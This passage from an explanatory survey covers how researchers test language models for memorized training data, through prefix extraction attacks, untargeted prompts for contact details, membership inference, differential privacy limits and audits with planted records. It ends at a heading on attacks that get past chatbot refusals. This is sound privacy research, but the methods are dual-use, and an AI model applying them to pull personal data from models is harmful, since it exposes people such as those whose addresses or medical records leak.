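A failed extraction attack shows only that this procedure, with this budget, did not recover the text. Google tested VaultGemma on about a million training passages and detected no memorization. If these were a simple random sample, the true rate of memorization by this test would be below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. A trillion tokens of training text contain ten billion 100-token passages, so a rate of three in a million would mean 30,000 memorized passages.

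A random sample contains few of the heavily repeated texts that models are most likely to memorize. Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead tested the differentially private model VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile and whose 50-token prefix has only one continuation there. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, and 12.7% within a 10% edit distance. With five samples per passage, the exact rate rose to 9.8%. Gemma 2 2B, a larger model with a similar training recipe but no differential privacy, completed 10.9% in one try and 13.6% in five.

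Diwan and colleagues couldn't see VaultGemma's training data, so they had to assume that it included these passages. They also chose passages that are unusually easy to extract, so 7.6% does not estimate the overall rate. Google's result is compatible with theirs. Differential privacy of this kind limits the influence of each record, but a passage that appears in many records can still have a large combined influence. A developer could fairly cite Google's test as evidence that VaultGemma seldom reproduces typical training text, but not as evidence that it has memorized nothing.

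The number of samples matters just as much when the target is a single address. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving Tamworth's address when prompted with the words on the choir's page. A tester who takes 100 samples has about a 90% chance of never seeing the address, and would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Any such result also applies to only one prompt. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly tested prefixes in isolation, and compares a continuation's probability after the prefix alone with its probability when other text surrounds the prefix. An outside tester may not have the right prefix, since the choir could have rewritten its page after the crawler copied it. Most of the experiments above also used base models rather than chatbots trained to refuse.

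Diwan and colleagues also tried an untargeted attack on VaultGemma. They sent it 200 short, generic prompts for the contact details of people with common first names, then searched the web for the details it gave. In two cases, the details matched real people. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove memorization, because they could not check whether the details were in the training data.

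## When does a recovered string prove that the model memorized it?

A model can reproduce training text exactly without having memorized it, most obviously when the text is already in the prompt. Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia articles from its training data. It repeated 70.1% of them exactly, compared with 70.6% for 3,000 articles written after the training data ended. The difference is within sampling error, so the high success rate on training text is evidence only that the model can copy.

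Nobody would use this as a serious extraction attack, but more sophisticated methods can fail in the same way. In one of them, a program searches for a string of tokens that makes the model output a chosen sentence, and the tester counts the sentence as memorized if the string is shorter than the sentence. Cooper and colleagues ran a version of this on Llama 2 13B and succeeded both with a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky and with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended. The method's success with Gretzky's line therefore doesn't show that Llama 2 memorized it, though it may well have.

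Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues noticed the copying problem in 2021 and avoided it by using only short prefixes. They still got false alarms from text such as the numbers from 1 to 100, which a model will continue correctly whether or not it has seen that exact list. As a more general remedy, Cooper and colleagues propose running the same test on comparable text that the model can't have memorized.

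### The matched comparison

The tester starts with a candidate, the text that the model may have memorized, and collects matched controls. The controls should come from the same kind of source and have the same format and length. The tester then scores every text using the same model, kind of prompt and decoding method. The score is usually the probability that the model produces the text.

The candidate's rank among the controls gives what statisticians call a conformal p-value:

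p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate) ÷ (1 + number of controls)

With 999 controls, p is 0.001 if none scores as high as the candidate, and 0.01 if nine do. The tester chooses in advance an acceptable false-positive rate, which is the share of unseen texts the test would wrongly flag as memorized, and claims memorization only if p is no higher than that rate. This is the same as setting a threshold on the score. With 5,000 controls and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the candidate has to score higher than the fifth-highest control.

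The test assumes exchangeability, which means that if the model had never seen the candidate, the candidate's score should look like one more draw from the same pool as the controls' scores. It would then be equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the ranking, and would land in the top five about 0.1% of the time. The tester doesn't need to know anything else about how the scores are distributed. The test also controls for copying, because a prompt that contains the answer raises the controls' scores as much as the candidate's.

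The number of controls limits how strong a claim can be. A tester with 5,000 controls can't certify a false-positive rate below 1 in 5,001. The certified rate is an average over the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a certified rate of 0.1%, the true rate for a particular set will usually be between about 0.03% and 0.2%.

The guarantee covers one candidate at a time. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, testing 5,000 email addresses that the model never saw would produce about five false alarms on average. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm across those tests below 0.1% would require about five million controls. A candidate that falls short of the threshold may still be memorized, since another prompt or decoding method might reveal it.

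### Why short matches mislead

Cooper and colleagues applied the method to OLMo 2 32B, this time using the base model, with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. As controls, they used 5,000 passages from articles dated 2024, after the training data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and looked at its continuation, first over 10 tokens and then over 50.

| OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia | 10 tokens | 50 tokens |
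|---|---|---|
| Training texts reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor, from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability needed to claim memorization, at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training texts above that probability, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

A tester who looked only at 10-token matches in training text would report that the model had memorized 7.54% of the passages, but the model produces such matches about a quarter as often on text it has never seen. At 50 tokens, only one of the 5,000 controls matched, and it turned out to contain text from before the cutoff. The floor is 0.04% instead of 0.02% because the formula adds one to the count.

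In the last two rows, the model reproduces far fewer 50-token passages than 10-token ones, but the longer passages give better evidence and reveal more memorization. A model is so unlikely to reproduce 50 tokens of text it hasn't seen that even a probability of one in 100,000 suggests memorization. A capable model can often predict 10 tokens of unseen text, so a passage of that length needs a probability above 0.95 to suggest the same.

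### When the controls are wrong

Controls can fail in two ways. If they are harder to predict than the candidates for some reason other than memorization, their low scores will set the threshold too low and the tester will claim too much memorization. If some of the controls were in the training data, their high scores will raise the threshold and the tester will claim too little.

This kind of contamination is hard to avoid because new articles often reuse old text. Cooper and colleagues found 12 contaminated passages among their 5,000 Wikipedia controls. Removing those 12 raised the estimated share of memorized passages from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest false-positive rate the controls allowed.

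Some texts have no good match. There can be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a tester can only compare the existing ones with other detective fiction that the model has not seen, and should say so. Famous sentences are even harder to match. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) tested whether the probabilities that OLMo 2 models give to literary sentences reveal which ones were in the training data. The evidence became strong only for sentences duplicated about a thousand times or more. Those were mostly opening lines, verses and popular quotations, and it would be very hard to find unseen sentences that are equally famous.

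Researchers also disagree about what counts as unseen text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers extracted passages from a model, deleted them from its training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages word for word when only exact matches had been deleted, but about 1% when approximate matches had been deleted too. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against treating extraction as proof of memorization than the 40% figure alone suggests.

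Cooper and colleagues reply that a model trained on a near-duplicate has in effect seen the text, so completing it still reflects memorization. The drop from 40% to 1% supports them. For privacy, it makes little difference whether the model learned Ilse Tamworth's address from the choir's page or from a directory that copied the page with different punctuation, but it matters to a developer who deletes the choir's page and assumes that this removes the address.

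*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* also reports experiments with training sets deliberately built to share no long run of words with a chosen text. A model trained on them could still complete the text exactly, so a verbatim completion doesn't logically prove that the text was in the training data. Such a completion is unlikely to happen by accident, though, because someone has to design the training set around the text.

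Most commercial developers don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't check whether a recovered passage was in it. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) argues that a claim of extraction can still be valid if the output is long enough, and close enough to the suspected source, that memorization is by far the most plausible explanation. The claim should also be no broader than the evidence. When the training data is undisclosed, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) limits its claims to the passages recovered, since a passage could have reached the training data through a quotation or review. Likewise, recovering Tamworth's address would not show that the model had been trained on the choir's whole website.

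### Memorized text that nobody will see

Cooper and colleagues also tested four whole books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, pairing each with a book that the same author published after the training cutoff. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the control was Dan Brown's 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*. They divided every book into overlapping 50-token passages and calculated the probability the model assigned to each one given the 50 tokens before it.

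Each book's threshold was the highest score of any passage in its control book, rounded up to the next power of ten. The controls were meant to be comparable prose that the model had not seen, but Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen. Cooper and colleagues checked quotations like these by hand and removed them from the controls before setting the thresholds. The thresholds have no certified false-positive rate because the study examined particular books and did not sample from a population.

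By this standard, the model had memorized more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%), just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and nearly a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates (31.3%). Only one passage passed from Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, which was also in the training data. The result for *The Da Vinci Code* doesn't depend much on borderline cases. When Cooper and colleagues made the threshold 100,000 times higher, the passages that passed still covered 55.6% of the book.

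Much less of the book is extractable in practice. Cooper and colleagues call a passage extractable if it has at least a 95% chance of appearing within a realistic number of attempts, which they set at 100,000 for illustration. Such passages cover 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*, or 18.7% if copies with up to five edits also count.

The gap arises because a passage counts as memorized if it is more probable than comparable unseen text, and the probability of unseen text shrinks with every extra token. To extract the passage, an attacker has to get all 50 tokens right within a fixed number of tries. The memorization threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* was 10⁻²¹, or a geometric mean of about 0.38 per token. To appear within 100,000 attempts, the whole passage needs a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.81 per token. A passage whose tokens average 0.6 is therefore clearly memorized, but an attacker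 would need hundreds of billions of samples to see it.

Short texts can appear often in a model's output without proving memorization. A 10-token Wikipedia continuation with a probability of 0.5 will appear in about half of all samples, but that probability is well below the 0.95 needed to claim memorization, and the continuation may just be a good guess.

Whether text counts as extractable also depends on the decoding method. The beam search described earlier, which takes little compute, recovered exact passages that random sampling would probably not have produced in 100,000 attempts. These passages covered 1.8% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Text with a low sampling probability can therefore still be exposed to someone who can run the model with a different decoding method.

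### Guessing an address from a name

Email addresses are short, and many can be guessed from the owner's name, so tests for personal data are especially prone to false positives. *On the Privacy of LLMs* partly addresses this by checking recovered details against a list of 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that appear both in the original Enron emails and in the copy used for training. This rules out invented details, but a model that has learned how a company forms its addresses will often guess one on the list without having memorized it.

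Luo and colleagues tried to separate guessing from memorization in 32 languages. They used three multilingual models with 560 million to 13 billion parameters, all trained on mC4, a public web collection. They took about 49,000 examples from mC4, each linking a person's name to an email address and a phone number. They gave each model the 100 tokens before the address or number and checked whether its greedy continuation contained it.

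They then measured how much of the answer was already in the prompt:

overlap = length of the longest run of characters shared by prompt and answer ÷ length of answer

The calculation ignores capitalization, spaces and punctuation. For an email address, Luo and colleagues calculate the overlap separately for the part before the @ sign and for the domain, without endings such as ".org", then average the two scores, weighted by length. For a phone number, they compare only the digits.

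Suppose the prompt is "Questions about fees go to our treasurer, Ilse Tamworth, at". If the model answers ilse.tamworth@example.org, the prompt contains all 12 letters before the @ sign and two consecutive letters of "example" (the "am" in Tamworth). The overlap is 14 of 19 letters, or 0.74. If it answers heronlake52@example.org, the prompt contains only two consecutive characters of "heronlake52" and two of "example", so the overlap is 4 of 18 characters, or 0.22.

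In the largest model, nearly all the successes were of the first kind.

| 13-billion-parameter model | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly reproduced | 527 (1.08%) | 118 (0.23%) |
| Average overlap when reproduced | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Average overlap when not reproduced | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Success rate when overlap is below 0.5 | Close to zero | Close to zero |

Half of the phone numbers came from French pages, where many numbers on the same page were almost identical. Luo and colleagues read through the successful extractions and found that the prompt often already contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number that differed from the phone number by one or two digits.

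Prompts that gave only a name, or a name and one other detail, produced even less. Across six such prompts, the largest model gave a correct email address 0.06% of the time. Of its 172 successes, 143 were Gmail addresses, nearly all similar to the owner's name. It gave 12 correct phone numbers, all in Russian, and the digits of each were part of the email address in the prompt.

The most convincing evidence comes from a comparison with unseen data. Luo and colleagues collected 16,826 more examples whose email addresses were not in the training data, and ran the same tests. At any given level of overlap, the models recovered these addresses about as often as the ones they had been trained on. The probabilities that the largest model gave to the correct answers also followed almost the same pattern in both groups. On average, then, the training addresses had no visible advantage, but sampling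 error could easily hide a few dozen memorized addresses among 49,000.

Luo and colleagues also asked for personal data without naming anyone, generating 20,000 continuations for each language and type of data. The largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers; each total was less than 0.3% of what it generated. Many of the email addresses were generic ones beginning with "info" or "service". A made-up phone number in the right format will sometimes match a real one, so these counts would need their own controls before anyone could treat them as evidence of memorization.

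Finally, they ran eight membership inference attacks on about 24,500 passages containing email addresses, in 25 languages. They scored each attack by the probability that it ranks a random training passage above a random unseen one, so guessing scores 0.5. For the largest model, average scores were between 0.5 and 0.6. When the attacks were set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen passages, they correctly flagged only 1.3% to 1.7% of training passages, so they barely distinguished the two groups.

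### How far this result reaches

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies mistook guessing for memorization and so overstated the privacy risk. The comparison with unseen addresses supports this well for the models they tested. The overlap measure on its own is weaker evidence because it can either overstate or understate memorization.

A model may have memorized an address even when the overlap is high. Ilse Tamworth's name still leaves several possible forms, such as ilse.tamworth and itamworth, and a model that memorized the address would get it right more reliably than one that guessed. The domain can also raise the overlap of an address that nobody could guess. If the choir's page mentions its website at example.org before giving the treasurer's address, the overlap for heronlake52@example.org rises from 0.22 to exactly 0.5. The address is then no longer among those with an overlap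 below 0.5, where Luo and colleagues look for genuine memorization.

A low overlap doesn't rule out guessing either. The largest model recovered one email address from a Belarusian page with an overlap of zero, but it may have guessed the address by spelling the owner's name in Latin letters. Belarusian normally uses the Cyrillic alphabet, and the overlap measure can't detect a name that has been converted from one alphabet to another. The model also recovered an English phone number with an overlap of 0.20 and a Swedish one with 0.33, which are harder to explain as guesses. Such cases are too few to suggest a widespread problem, but a privacy investigator would want to look at them first.

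A bigger uncertainty is whether the result holds for other models. Thirteen billion parameters is small by current standards, and models in the same family memorize more as they grow. Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J, an English-language model with 6 billion parameters, on the Enron emails. It reproduced 333 addresses, or 0.95%, again mostly where the prompt overlapped heavily with the answer. This extends the finding to another model and dataset, but not to larger models. It also casts some doubt on the much higher rate, 19.63%, that Subramani and colleagues reported for Pythia 6.9B, since some of those addresses may have been guessable from the preceding text.

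Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) found contrary evidence in much larger models. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, they removed Enron addresses that follow common name-based patterns. Models of up to 671 billion parameters still produced some of the remaining addresses but none of the invented addresses used as controls, which is hard to explain by guessing. The difference from Luo and colleagues' results may be due to model size, but repetition could also explain it, since an employee's address can appear in the headers of hundreds of emails.

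A tester could check whether a model had memorized Tamworth's address without the overlap measure, by comparing the address with matched controls placed after the same words from the choir's page. Real addresses from similar pages published after the training data ended would be better controls than invented ones such as otterfield38@example.org, though invented ones are easier to make. People don't choose their addresses at random, so a model might score a real address higher than an invented one even if neither was in its training data. If Tamworth's address scored higher than all of 999 of these real addresses, p would be 0.001.

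Developers and researchers who can train their own models can compare two models instead of two sets of texts. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for a procedure that got a model to reveal more of the addresses it had been trained on. The procedure produced no gain in a matched model that had never seen those addresses.

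## What do membership inference attacks add?

The strongest membership inference attacks also compare models trained with and without a text. The tester already has the text, such as a saved copy of the choir's page, and only needs to learn whether it was in the training data, so the model never has to reproduce it. In principle, this could show whether a developer trained on the page at all, which refusals and failed extraction attacks leave uncertain. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) calls membership inference the most general form of data leakage and extraction a stronger attack. Experiments show that extraction can still succeed on language models that resist membership inference, although this ranking would seem to rule that out.

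### From loss to likelihood ratios

Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced membership inference attacks to machine learning in 2017. They trained "shadow models" on datasets whose contents they knew, and used these models to learn how a model's responses to its training examples differ from its responses to other examples (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025, *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*).

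The simplest version needs only the model's loss on the text, which for a language model is

loss = −(log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(token n)) ÷ n

where each probability takes the earlier tokens into account. A probability of 0.9 for every token gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so the attacker sets a threshold and guesses that any text with a lower loss was a member, meaning that it was in the training data.

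However, some texts are easy for any model to predict. A standard cookie notice will have a low loss whether or not that copy was in the training data. The choir's page, with its unusual names and address, may have a high loss even after training. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) points out that attacks with a single threshold can't reliably tell non-members that are easy to predict from members that are hard to predict.

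Attackers therefore try to correct for difficulty. They usually subtract the loss of a reference model that probably never saw the text. If the target model's loss is 2.8 on the choir's page and 0.5 on the cookie notice, and the reference model's losses are 3.0 and 0.5, only the choir's page looks like a member. Other attacks divide the loss by the text's compressed file size, compare the loss with that of slightly altered copies, or score only the text's least probable tokens.

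Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, turned this correction into a statistical test, the likelihood-ratio attack. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the text and some without, and records each model's loss on it. The attacker then fits one bell curve to the losses of each group, and calculates

likelihood ratio = probability density of the target's loss if trained on the text ÷ density if not

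Suppose the losses on the choir's page average 2.8 for models trained on it and 3.0 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.82, the ratio is about 5, so this loss is about five times as likely if the page was in the training data.

### Five members and 99 false alarms

Most texts that anyone might test were not in the training data, so an attack can flag members at five times the rate of non-members and still be wrong about most of the texts it flags. For example, if an attack correctly flags 5% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members, and an investigator runs it on 10,000 texts of which 100 are members, it flags about 5 members (5% of 100) and 99 non-members (1% of 9,900). Fewer than one in twenty of the flagged texts was in the training data. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack would flag the same 5 members but only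 about 10 non-members.

Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should judge attacks by how many training examples they correctly identify at a very low false-positive rate, rather than by average accuracy. They compare two hypothetical attacks with the same average accuracy. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every user, and so doesn't violate anyone's privacy as the first does.

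The simple loss attack has a similar problem. On an image classifier, it was right 60% of the time when half of the images were members. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should have been the most likely members, it was right only 48% of the time. It was right about all of the 1% with the highest loss, so it was much better at ruling images out than at identifying members. The likelihood-ratio attack identified about ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates.

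Most studies of language models still report the AUC, the ranking score that Luo and colleagues used. It is an average, and guessing gives 0.5. If an attack recognizes 1% of members perfectly and can't distinguish the rest from non-members, its AUC is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. A model could therefore have memorized a small group of texts thoroughly even if the AUC is close to 0.5.

### Why early results disagreed

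In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They took members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set, so both groups came from the same sources and dates. No attack scored above 0.6 on any type of text except GitHub code, and most scored close to 0.5, which is chance. Luo and colleagues also found near-random results on passages in 25 languages that contained email addresses.

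Duan and colleagues give two main explanations. The first is that developers usually train a model on an enormous collection about once, so each text leaves little trace. In their tests, scores were higher for models trained on the same data several times. The second is that non-members often repeat text from the training set. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members also appeared in the training set.

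Some earlier studies had reported scores above 0.7. Their members were typically texts from before the model's training cutoff and their non-members were newer, so an attack could succeed by detecting a text's date. Duan and colleagues reproduced the effect by replacing their Wikipedia non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The best attack's score on the 12-billion-parameter model rose from 0.579 to 0.796, although the model and the attack were the same. Al Sahili and colleagues describe work by another group in which a program separated members from non-members almost perfectly on some popular benchmarks, based only on which words each text contained and without using the language model. Newer benchmarks such as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) are designed to control for such differences.

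Another problem is that membership depends on a text's exact wording, but a model can learn the same information from a different version. Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in member texts with a random one, and the loss attack then flagged none of them as members at any of the thresholds they tried. Replacing 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning also made most attacks miss them. The altered texts are technically non-members, but they still contain most of the original information. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) makes the same point about paraphrased records. An attack could therefore correctly classify the choir's page as a non-member even though the model had learned Ilse Tamworth's address from a reworded copy.

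### What stronger attacks found

The attacks that Duan and colleagues tested were fairly weak, since training many reference models on a full-sized collection is usually too expensive. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, did so at a smaller scale, training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on random subsets of a web collection. Because the subsets were random, members and non-members didn't differ systematically in date or topic.

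With 128 reference models, the likelihood-ratio attack did only modestly better than guessing. When models trained once on an amount of data suited to their size, AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, with no steady trend by model size. Repetition clearly helped the attack, whose AUC was 0.620 against a 44-million-parameter model trained once on a full collection and 0.744 against one trained twice on half of it. Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what weaker attacks could achieve in the same setting.

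The attack's verdict on the same text also often changed when Hayes and colleagues repeated the training with different random choices. For many texts, they could not statistically distinguish the verdict from a coin flip. A data protection authority that wants to know about one particular page therefore shouldn't rely heavily on such a verdict, even if the attack does better than chance on average.

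Membership inference is more promising for large sets of texts than for single ones. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that the attack still works on language models, but only when testers combine evidence from several documents. Averaging the scores reduces noise. If an attack has an AUC of 0.55 on single texts, its AUC on groups of 100 would be about 0.9, provided that the scores are independent and normally distributed, and that each group is either entirely in the training data or entirely outside it. This approach could therefore help a newspaper with thousands of articles, but not a person whose address appears on one page.

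*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer attack that needs only a model's written replies, so it works on commercial chatbots that don't reveal token probabilities. The researchers give the model the first half of a text, usually collect 50 continuations, and measure how much of the real second half reappears in matching runs of words. This is close to a prefix attack that counts partial matches.

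On Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and after March 2024, the attack scored 0.84 for GPT-4. Hallinan and colleagues then built a harder test from old and new versions of the same articles, and the score fell to 0.57. Scores on the harder test ranged from 0.55 to 0.64 across all the models. Dates and topics therefore probably explain much of the apparent success on the easier test. The harder test may slightly understate the attack's success, because a new version of an article can keep sentences from the old one, which the model may have seen.

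Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, score each token separately. The score has two parts:

token score = log(target probability ÷ average reference probability) + D

D measures how much the target model's probabilities for all possible next tokens differ from those of the reference models. If the target model gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the reference models average 0.01, the first part is log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. The score for the whole text is the average over all its tokens.

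Separate scores for each token are useful because most words in a document aren't private. In one of Tao and Shokri's tests, the two texts with the highest overall scores averaged 0.45 and 0.44, but the personal details in them averaged only 0.24 and 0.18. Likewise, an attack on the choir's page might succeed because the model memorized a rehearsal notice, even if it hasn't memorized the address. A tester who knows where the address is can look at the scores for those tokens alone.

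Hayes and colleagues chose the likelihood-ratio attack after finding that it clearly outperformed RMIA, the attack on which InfoRMIA builds. Tao and Shokri dispute this comparison because they say the version of RMIA tested differed from the published one. In their view, the two attacks perform about equally well with many reference models, and RMIA performs better with few. The dispute affects which attack a tester should choose, but it doesn't suggest that either would have scored far above 0.7.

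### Where membership inference and extraction disagree

Hayes and colleagues checked whether the texts their attack detected were also extractable. They took the 1,000 texts it ranked as most likely to be in the training data of a 140-million-parameter model. Of these, 713 were in the training data, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. They then gave the model 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50.

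The member most likely to be generated had a probability of about 0.0067, so an attacker would need roughly 340 samples for a 90% chance of seeing that text. For most of the 1,000 texts, the probability was below about 10⁻⁴³, too low for any attacker to draw enough samples. Training can raise a text's probability enough to detect without making the text likely to appear, as with the memorized passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that nobody could realistically extract. But Hayes and colleagues' model was very small, and larger models memorize more, so the share of detectable texts that are also extractable could be higher in a commercial model.

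Membership inference attacks can also perform poorly where extraction succeeds, and this disagreement matters more for privacy than the opposite one. On the Pile as a whole, the best of Duan and colleagues' membership inference attacks on a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 0.549. Al Sahili and colleagues ran a prefix attack on a Pythia model of the same size and recovered the exact 50-token continuation for 62.5% of their prefixes, although each 100-token passage appeared only once in the Pile. A low membership inference score is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorized little.

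These results are compatible because the two groups tested different texts. Duan and colleagues sampled ordinary documents and averaged the results. Al Sahili and colleagues took 1,000 passages from a public extraction challenge, whose organizers had picked passages that are fairly easy to extract. The 62.5% figure therefore can't be applied to typical training text, but it does show that a model can reproduce many passages exactly even when membership inference on random documents barely beats guessing.

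Al Sahili and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether membership inference helps an attacker extract text. They had GPT-Neo 1.3B write 20 continuations for each prefix, then used 11 scoring methods to choose the one most likely to be the original. Choosing the continuation with the highest probability was right 50.8% of the time, and the best of the other methods reached only about 51%.

The scores were more useful for deciding which of the chosen continuations to believe, since about half were wrong. The best method compared how probable a continuation was with and without the true prefix. With its threshold set to accept 5% of the wrong continuations, it accepted 40.9% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 continuations, it accepted about 208 right ones and 25 wrong ones, so nearly nine in ten of those it accepted were right. It also rejected about 300 right ones. Plain probability did almost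 as well, accepting 37.2% of the right continuations at the same error rate. An attacker who recovers a possible phone number can therefore often judge whether to trust it without a sophisticated method.

### When membership is the secret

Showing that a record was in a model's training data can reveal private information, even if the model never reproduces a word of the record. If a hospital trains a model on the records of its HIV clinic, anyone who can show that a particular person's record was included learns that the person is a patient there. By contrast, nobody is harmed by the discovery that a public page about choir fees was in the training data. Carlini and colleagues count the reliable identification of even a few people in a medical dataset as a privacy violation in itself. Hallinan and colleagues trace this idea to work on genetic privacy in 2008.

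Duan and colleagues note that an attacker needs a candidate text for membership inference, but only the beginning of one for a prefix attack. A stranger is unlikely to have Tamworth's clinic record, but a relative or an insurer might have a copy of a letter from it.

The models most likely to contain such records are also easier to attack. An organization that adapts a model to its own files typically trains it on a small collection several times over. When Hallinan and colleagues tested models on the examples used to teach them to follow instructions, a simple loss attack scored up to 0.92. That score may be somewhat inflated, because the non-members came from other instruction datasets and could have differed in style.

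Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two small models for three epochs on 2,000 Enron emails containing phone numbers and 14,500 other emails. A prefix attack on the two models recovered 33.5% and 44.8% of the phone numbers that appeared in one training example, and 73.6% and 94.4% of those that appeared in five. The models' probabilities separated correct numbers from incorrect ones with an AUC of about 0.91. Membership inference and extraction both work well under these conditions, so a hospital can't rely on the weak attack results for models trained on the public web.

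### What differential privacy guarantees

An attack may fail because it is weak, so a stronger one might still succeed. Differential privacy instead limits how well any attack can work, including attacks not yet invented. The usual training method caps how much any one record can change the model's weights at each step, then adds random noise to mask the remaining influence. The guarantee is described by epsilon (ε), which limits how much a record can change the probability of any outcome, and delta (δ), a small allowance for exceptions.

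Formally, for any set of possible models, the probability that training produces one of them with the record is at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus δ. Now take the set of models for which an attack would answer "member". The probability of landing in that set with the record is the attack's true-positive rate, and the probability without it is the false-positive rate. Therefore

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

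Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, to satisfy differential privacy with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. Since e² is about 7.4, no attack with a false-positive rate of 1% can identify more than 7.4% of members. If an investigator tested 10,000 texts, of which 100 were members, the attack would correctly flag at most about 7 members and wrongly flag about 99 non-members.

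The guarantee also limits extraction. Suppose a model trained without the choir's page would produce Tamworth's address once in ten billion samples. If the page is in the training data, the probability, averaged over the randomness of training, is at most 7.4 times as high plus δ, which is less than one in a billion.

This protection covers one training sequence, which for VaultGemma is 1,024 tokens, and not one person. If a text appears in k sequences, e^ε becomes e^(kε). With two copies, the limit on true positives at a 1% false-positive rate rises from 7.4% to about 55%. With three, it exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer rules out a leak, though a leak may still not happen. The guarantee therefore gave practically no protection to the passages that Diwan and colleagues extracted from VaultGemma if Google's collection contained them at least five times, as the Pile does.

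The noise also makes the model worse. Google said that VaultGemma performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Hallinan and colleagues observe that such privacy guarantees can be more cautious than necessary and reduce a model's usefulness too much, which is one reason developers rely on audits instead.

### Audits with planted records

In the most reliable kind of audit, a developer invents some records, adds a random half of them to the training data, and keeps the rest as controls. After training, the developer runs a membership inference attack on all of them. The developer knows for certain which of the records were in the training data, and because the split was random, the attack can't use dates or topics to tell the two groups apart.

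The result can also expose a false privacy guarantee, because the inequality works in reverse:

ε ≥ log((true-positive rate − δ) ÷ false-positive rate)

Suppose a developer plants 500 records, holds back another 500, and claims an ε of 2. If an attack flags 250 of the planted records and 5 of the others, the rates are 50% and 1%, which implies an ε of at least log 50, or 3.9. Allowing for sampling error lowers this bound to about 3, still above 2, so the claim is probably wrong, perhaps because of a software bug. A stricter audit would repeat the training, since records planted in the same model can affect one another. If the attack finds nothing, the developer learns only that this attack didn't contradict the claim.

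Outsiders can rarely do any of this. Carlini and colleagues point out that planting records means changing the training process, which is why most audits run membership inference on the data already there. The choice of records also matters, because a string of random characters may be easier or harder to detect than an address in an ordinary sentence. A developer worried about pages like the choir's would do better to plant invented addresses on realistic pages, with different numbers of copies, and to run extraction attacks on them as well. Wei and colleagues planted invented biographies in much the same way.

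## Do refusals hold when someone tries to extract the data?

Outsiders can't plant records in a commercial model, so they have to attack the finished product, including its trained refusals, to find out what it has memorized. Nasr, Rando and colleagues developed two such attacks in late 2023 and early 2024, which they describe in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025). They tried both on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of them on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have long since replaced all three, so the measured extraction rates are weak evidence about today's products. The study is still useful because it compares what the same chatbots revealed under ordinary prompts and under attack.

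### What ordinary prompts missed

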